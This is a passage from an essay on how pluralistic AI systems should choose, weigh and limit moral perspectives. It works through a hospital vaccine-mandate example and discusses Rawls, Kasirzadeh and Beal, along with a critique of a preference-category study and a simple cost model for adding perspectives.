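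This argument affects some of the nurses' intuitions more than others. If disgust evolved to protect people from disease, disgust at a vaccine works against that purpose, and the system has good reason to discount it as evidence about the vaccine. Resentment of a boss who gives orders about one's body is harder to discount, since people have always had to deal with others who abuse their power. The manager's intuitions are open to doubt too. Sympathy developed for dealing with individuals, so her sympathy for one frail patient may be a poor guide to a policy that affects thousands.

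A successful debunking argument removes a reason to believe something without showing that it is false. A nurse who feels disgust, for example, may also have a good argument about consent. Deliberation also needs starting points, such as the judgment that suffering is bad, and people seem to get these from intuition. So Greene's argument can change how much weight a system gives to particular intuitions, but it can't produce a list of perspectives.

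### The democratic reply

Elections don't give more weight to voters whose intuitions are reliable. One reason is that people who have to live under a rule should have a say in it, even if they reason badly. Another is that nobody can be trusted to judge who reasons well. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and a hospital that tested its nurses' intuitions for reliability might rate its critics as unreliable.

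In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) defend a related view about AI systems that try to help people flourish. They warn that such a system becomes paternalistic if it hides its norms and pushes users towards a limited set of values. They want users and communities to decide what a system should aim for, but say this doesn't mean satisfying every preference. For example, a user might knowingly choose a system that holds her to her long-term goals when she is tempted to ignore them. The principle is harder to apply to the mandate, because the manager, the nurses and the patients all belong to the community but want different things.

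Greene's argument and the democratic reply are compatible if we distinguish between the things the system is asked to do. When the manager asks what her nurses think, the system has no reason to leave out the one who feels disgust. When she asks which policy would be best, it can report that nurse's objection and explain why disgust is weak evidence about the vaccine's safety. If the nurses vote, her vote counts as much as anyone else's. But a claim to be heard doesn't entitle her to get her way, especially when patients would bear the risk.

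### What psychology can still contribute

Once the hospital has chosen an aim, psychological evidence can help achieve it. If the hospital wants advice that no sizeable group of nurses finds one-sided, the designer can use psychologists' lists to look for omissions, such as the lack of an item for liberty in the six foundations. Kirgis found that language models tend to treat disloyalty as less serious than people do, and the designer can correct for that too.

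Psychology could also help predict who will find an answer one-sided. Suppose 100 nurses read a draft, and ten say it leaves out something important. If nine of those ten are among the 20 nurses who care most about liberty, then 45% of that group object, compared with about 1% of the others. A designer who looked only at the overall 10% would miss this difference. She could compare lists of perspectives by how well they predict such complaints, which is more relevant to her than how well they fit a questionnaire.

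A system can predict what a nurse will object to without representing her view. *Moral Foundations theory and political processes*, an essay about this kind of research, points out that people may be unaware of the factors that statistically explain their judgments, and may not endorse those factors when told about them. A liberty score could reveal a gap in the draft, but the system should fill it with what nurses say, not with the claim that a nurse objects because she scores high on liberty.

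### Which views to leave out

Even a system that represents people whose intuitions are unreliable has to reject some views, or at least refuse to act on them. In his Stanford lecture, Sorensen quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in 1993 that modern democracies contain many "incompatible yet reasonable comprehensive doctrines". A comprehensive doctrine is a general view of what matters in life, such as a religion or utilitarianism. Rawls thought people who reason carefully will still disagree about these doctrines, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences.

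For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that honest disagreement limits what they may force on anyone. This tests how people treat those who disagree with them, so a doctrine can pass even if it is false. A nurse who refuses a vaccine for religious reasons can pass, but she fails if she wants the hospital to stop giving it to anyone because her religion forbids it.

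Sorensen and colleagues' test, by contrast, also counts an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it. That would admit a popular view that denies a minority equal rights, and it might leave out a small, peaceful religion. Rawls's test does better in both cases, but it assumes the liberal idea that people should live together on terms they can all accept, so someone who rejects liberalism will think the test is biased. Rawls also designed it for the basic institutions of a state, so a designer who uses it for a hospital's staff policy or a chatbot's answers has to defend that use.

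Kazeev and Phan would rely on their fixed minimum standards instead. They say developers could cheaply train an AI to share the values of, for example, a degrowth environmentalist, a devout religious traditionalist or an official in a one-party state, but shouldn't. Rawls's test distinguishes between these people. The traditionalist can accept fair terms with non-believers, but the official supports a system that denies rival parties a fair chance at power. Kazeev and Phan's standard of lawfulness might not exclude the official, because he may be obeying his country's law. Their standard of factual accuracy covers a nurse's false belief about what the vaccine contains, which Rawls's test doesn't.

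All these tests seem to require a yes or no for each view. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* suggests more flexible limits, based on safety, rights and the domain, that apply separately to whether a system mentions a view, gives it weight, or acts on it. The system needn't give a harmful or oppressive view equal standing in deliberation, but it can still record the view as a risk to guard against. The table applies these limits to some views the hospital might encounter.

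| View | Mention it? | Give it weight? | Act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My religion forbids the injection | Yes | Yes | Possibly, with a transfer or regular testing |
| The vaccine changes people's DNA | Yes, with a correction | Only as a sign of mistrust | No, but offer nurses a chance to ask questions |
| Only foreign nurses should have to be vaccinated | As a risk of discrimination | No | No |

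The second row shows why the separation is useful. If the system never mentioned the false belief, the manager wouldn't know that she had to answer it. Someone still has to decide which views are oppressive, and the proposal's creators haven't tested it yet.

A system may also be justified in leaving out a value that nobody considers harmful. *From Talk to Triage* argues that pluralism is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers should identify the relevant values separately for each context, task and user. One of its examples is medical triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first. Loyalty to colleagues is a legitimate consideration in deciding whether to dismiss nurses who refuse a vaccine. In triage, it would be a reason to treat a colleague before a sicker stranger, and a good system should ignore it. So a designer can't use one list of acceptable values throughout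 the hospital.

### Who has the right to choose

These choices are part of a larger set that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) divides into two levels in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*. At the first level, developers decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them, and how to combine them when they conflict. At the second, they decide what makes those choices legitimate. She reviewed projects presented as pluralistic, collective or democratic, and found that developers often made the first-level choices somewhat arbitrarily and with little justification. She warns that without such justification, projects may end up as "pluralistic washings", which add some general perspectives without addressing the hard questions about democracy.

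A paper with the same title, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, calls the five parts criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy, and argues that the range of possible pluralistic values is far larger than people usually recognise. Even four options for each of the first four parts would give a designer 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, possible systems, all of which she could call pluralistic.

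Kasirzadeh thinks that moral foundations theory or Schwartz's values could help with the first level, by giving developers a better account of values than they get from asking raters which answer they prefer. Neither theory can settle the second level. The manager might choose the six foundations because psychologists recommend them, because the nurses voted for them, or because an ethics committee with patients on it approved them. The list would be the same in each case, but a nurse whose objection was missing from it would have different grounds for complaint. If the manager had relied only on psychologists, she could say that being experts in describing moral judgment gives them no authority over her. That complaint would be much weaker if she had taken part in a vote on the list.

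### Whether morality has basic elements to count

A designer could avoid some of these choices if morality had a fixed number of basic elements. Gray and Haidt disagree about the number, but Beal (2020), in *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?*, argues that both are wrong to count moral values, because no number of moral values can explain the breadth of morality. Beal argues that the more basic elements are "ontological frames", the ways people understand who they are and what they are dealing with.

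An earlier doctoral dissertation, *Raskolnikov's Confession* (Beal, 2018), sets out the argument in more detail. Beal accepts Haidt's case for several irreducible moral values, but argues that defining morality by moral values is circular, because nobody has explained what makes some values moral and others not. Beal thinks we should start from people's relationships with the people, places, creatures, objects and ideas they value. A person takes on responsibilities by being a sister, a soldier or a citizen, and those responsibilities can conflict.

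The main example in *The polyphony principle* (Beal, 2022) is the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who gives seven different explanations of his crime. Beal argues that each explanation is true but incomplete, and adds that someone can judge the same action both good and bad without contradicting themselves, because different descriptions of it make different details relevant.

Beal believes these conflicts would arise even if people had only one moral value. Suppose a nurse cares only about preventing suffering. As a nurse, she thinks of the patient she might infect, so she supports the mandate. As a friend, she thinks of the colleague who will lose her job, so she opposes it. As the mother of a small child, she worries about bringing an infection home, so she supports it. A system that represented her with a single score for care would miss this conflict, even if the score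 were accurate.

The charge of circularity is fair but less damaging than Beal suggests. *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* agrees that articles in moral psychology seldom define "moral", but its title warns against settling the definition too early. A hospital manager doesn't need a definition, because she should know what her nurses care about whether or not it counts as moral.

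The claim about frames is more useful to a designer because it gives her a reason to ask nurses which relationships are at stake for them, as well as which values they hold. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* similarly recommends that systems reason from roles, such as clinician, administrator or patient advocate, each with its own duties, evidence and authority. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) raises the same concern about the categories inside AI systems, which determine what can count as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. If the hospital's system stores each refusal as "medical", "religious" or "other", a nurse's distrust of her employer is recorded only as "other" before any perspectives are balanced.

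However, frames don't determine how many perspectives to list. The same nurse could also be a union member, a daughter and a taxpayer, and Beal offers no rule for when to stop adding frames. A novel can illustrate such conflicts, but it can't show how often real people have them. So Beal gives a designer a good reason not to treat five, six or seven as a fact about morality, but no other way to choose a number.

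### Twenty-one preferences, none of them moral

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. If so few categories could capture as much of the variation in moral outlooks, a designer would have a strong argument for a short list.

The researchers started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and choose the better one. After removing ties, longer conversations and non-English ones, they had 18,319 comparisons. GPT-4o suggested reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different preferences, and then grouped these into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons.

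The most common reasons were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), and others included conciseness, humour and following instructions. None is a moral value. The closest are "diversity", which covers both acknowledging different perspectives and offering varied options, and "comprehension", which includes empathy. Moral reasons were unlikely to appear because GPT-4o was asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons for each choice.

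It is also unclear what the 89% measures. The abstract applies it to variation across individuals, another passage to the 4,469 preferences, and a caption to the original dataset. It doesn't match the share of preferences in the paper's tables, where the 21 categories contain 2,752 of the 4,469, or 62%. It could be the share of comparisons that involve at least one of the categories. It can't measure variation between people, because the researchers didn't compare one person's choices with another's.

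Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 Americans to explain other people's choices using a list of possible reasons. These raters chose "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers take this as evidence that the categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. But this check has the same weakness as the one on *Value Kaleidoscope*, because the raters worked from a ready-made list.

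The number 21 depends on the 1% cut-off. The same table would give 13 categories with a 2% cut-off and seven with a 5% cut-off. A cut-off based on frequency may suit style, since a developer loses little by ignoring a taste that appears in one comparison in 200. It is a bad rule for moral objections, because a rare objection may matter enormously to the few people who hold it.

The categories do seem useful for what they actually describe. Training a model on the comparisons that involved conciseness shortened its answers by about 60%. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) explains why we shouldn't infer moral values directly from such choices. Preferences depend on the task and the person's expertise, culture and situation, as well as their values. Two nurses might prefer the same answer about vaccines, one because it is short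 and the other because it agrees with her views.

### What each added perspective costs

Even without a natural number of perspectives, a designer can ask how many are worth including. Suppose interviews with the nurses produce 20 equally important considerations about the mandate, and the designer groups them under seven perspectives. She starts with the perspective that covers the most considerations, then keeps adding the one that covers the most of those still missing.

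Each added perspective also takes the manager effort to consider. In this example, reading about a perspective takes one unit of effort, which is equal to the value of one consideration. Working out how it bears on each perspective already in the answer takes another half unit, so the third perspective takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2 units. All the numbers are invented.

| Perspective added | New considerations | Added cost | Net gain |
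|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' safety | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Nurses' freedom | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fairness between colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loyalty to the team | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Religious duty | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Trust in the employer | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Convenience | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The best short answer has three perspectives, which cover 15 of the 20 considerations for a net gain of 10.5. Including all seven would cover every consideration but reduce the net gain to 2.5, less than the manager would gain from reading about patients' safety alone. Much of the deduction is for reconciling the perspectives with each other, and the number of pairs to reconcile rises from three to 21 when all seven are included. If the manager had more time and every deduction were half as large, the best number would rise only to four, because the later perspectives add so little.

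The result is more sensitive to how much weight the designer gives each consideration. Religious duty covers only one consideration, but it may outweigh everything else for the nurse who holds it. If the designer counts it as four considerations instead of one, it becomes the third perspective to add, and the best list then has four perspectives. Whether to do this is a moral choice that the calculation can't settle, and the people affected could reasonably ask to take part in it.

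Adding perspectives one at a time can also give a worse list than choosing them together. Suppose there are six considerations. Perspective A covers 1, 2, 3 and 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. A designer who starts with A because it is the broadest can cover only five considerations with two perspectives. B and C together cover all six, which makes A unnecessary even though it covers the most by itself.

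Leaving a perspective out of a short answer to save time is different from excluding it as unreasonable, and the manager should be able to tell which the system has done. The system could name the other four perspectives in a final sentence and explain any of them if she asks. This would take her much less time than reading about all seven, and she would still know that there is a religious objection.

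### Different numbers for different systems

A steerable model answers from one outlook at a time, so the user doesn't have to reconcile it with the others. The main work is describing each outlook and checking the description with people who hold it. Suppose the benefits are the same as in the table. If the work of preparing each outlook counts as 0.8 on the same scale, all seven are worth including, but if it counts as 1.5, only the first four are. The developer also doesn't know what questions users will ask, which is a reason to include outlooks that matter little for this question.

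The number of outlooks she can describe accurately depends on how many people she can survey. She needs about 385 respondents from a large group who share an outlook to estimate what share of that group would choose a particular answer, within 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Seven outlooks would require about 2,700 people, and 40 would require 15,400. If she can't survey that many, she could offer fewer outlooks or accept less certainty about each. Either would be better than writing 40 confident descriptions without checking them.

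For a system that matches a population, the number of perspectives depends on how people's answers to different questions are related. If the hospital only wants to reproduce the 59, 29 and 12 split on one question, it needs just those three percentages and no perspectives. Suppose it asks about compulsory vaccination and compulsory masks, and half the nurses say yes to both while the other half say no to both. A system that treated the two answers as independent would wrongly predict that a quarter of nurses want compulsory vaccination but not compulsory masks. Two groups of equal size reproduce the answers exactly, and a third group would add nothing, however many different reasons the nurses have.

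The designer can test this by fitting the system to some of the nurses' answers and checking how well it predicts the rest. If a third group doesn't improve the predictions, she can leave it out. If the hospital later adds a question about religious exemptions, the nurses who say no to both requirements may disagree on it, and she would then need three groups.
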